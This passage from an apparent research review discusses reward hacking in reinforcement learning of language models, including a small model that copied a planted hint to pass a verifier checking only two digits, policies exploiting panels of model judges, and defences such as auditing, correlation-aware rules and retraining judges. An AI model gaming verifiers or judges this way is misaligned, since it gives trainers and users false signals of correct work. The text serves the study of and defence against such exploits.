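In their language-model experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned a reward. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of the responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

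Moya and colleagues then had an auditor check whether passing responses were correct. Their method computes the parameter change that would make the wrong ones less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall pass rate. With the pass rate held steady, any probability that wrong responses lose goes to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when the auditor checked every passing response and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them. This is a strong result, but the task had only one simple exploit and the auditor never made mistakes.

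The proof that the method works also assumes that the verifier passes every correct response. A strict panel rejects some correct responses, and if the policy stops producing those, total accuracy could fall even as false positives become rarer. Checking only passing responses wouldn't reveal this. But a strict panel also leaves fewer responses to audit. In the three-verifier example with 10% of responses correct, auditing a quarter of the passes means checking 4.6% of all responses under majority voting and 1.5% under all-must-pass.

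How much auditing a trainer needs varies widely. Auditing one percent was nearly enough for Rentschler and Roberts, but Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier on every second step to stop their worst exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's own most common answer determined the reward. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

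### Correlation-aware rules in training

Gupta and Joshi point out in their October 2026 survey that nobody had tested CARE, or the correlation-aware methods Kohli tried, as rewards in reinforcement learning. Two other methods use correlations during training, but between rewards that measure different things. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) combines rewards for qualities such as accuracy and format. *CorrGRPO* (2026) was developed for multiple rewards, such as whether a program runs and whether it passes its tests.

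CorrGRPO makes the combined update smaller as the rewards become more correlated. If the rewards came from a panel of judges, this would slow training without changing the ranking of responses, so an exploit that every judge accepts would still score highest.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) used ensembles of judges as rewards, but trained for only 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate experiment in which policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit biases that researchers had planted in judges. A run of 100 steps could therefore end before a collapse began.

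Correlation-aware rules may also bring only modest gains. In Afrin and Shihab's test, weighting the judges by their correlations led to a correct choice on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain average. The correlations may also change during training, which could make weights chosen beforehand outdated. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning continued.

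Whether CARE helps also depends on the kind of exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained on GSM8K easily exploited model judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which may have no obvious feature, such as unusual length, for CARE to correct.

Retraining the judge has more direct support. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject exploits that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found exploits that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.
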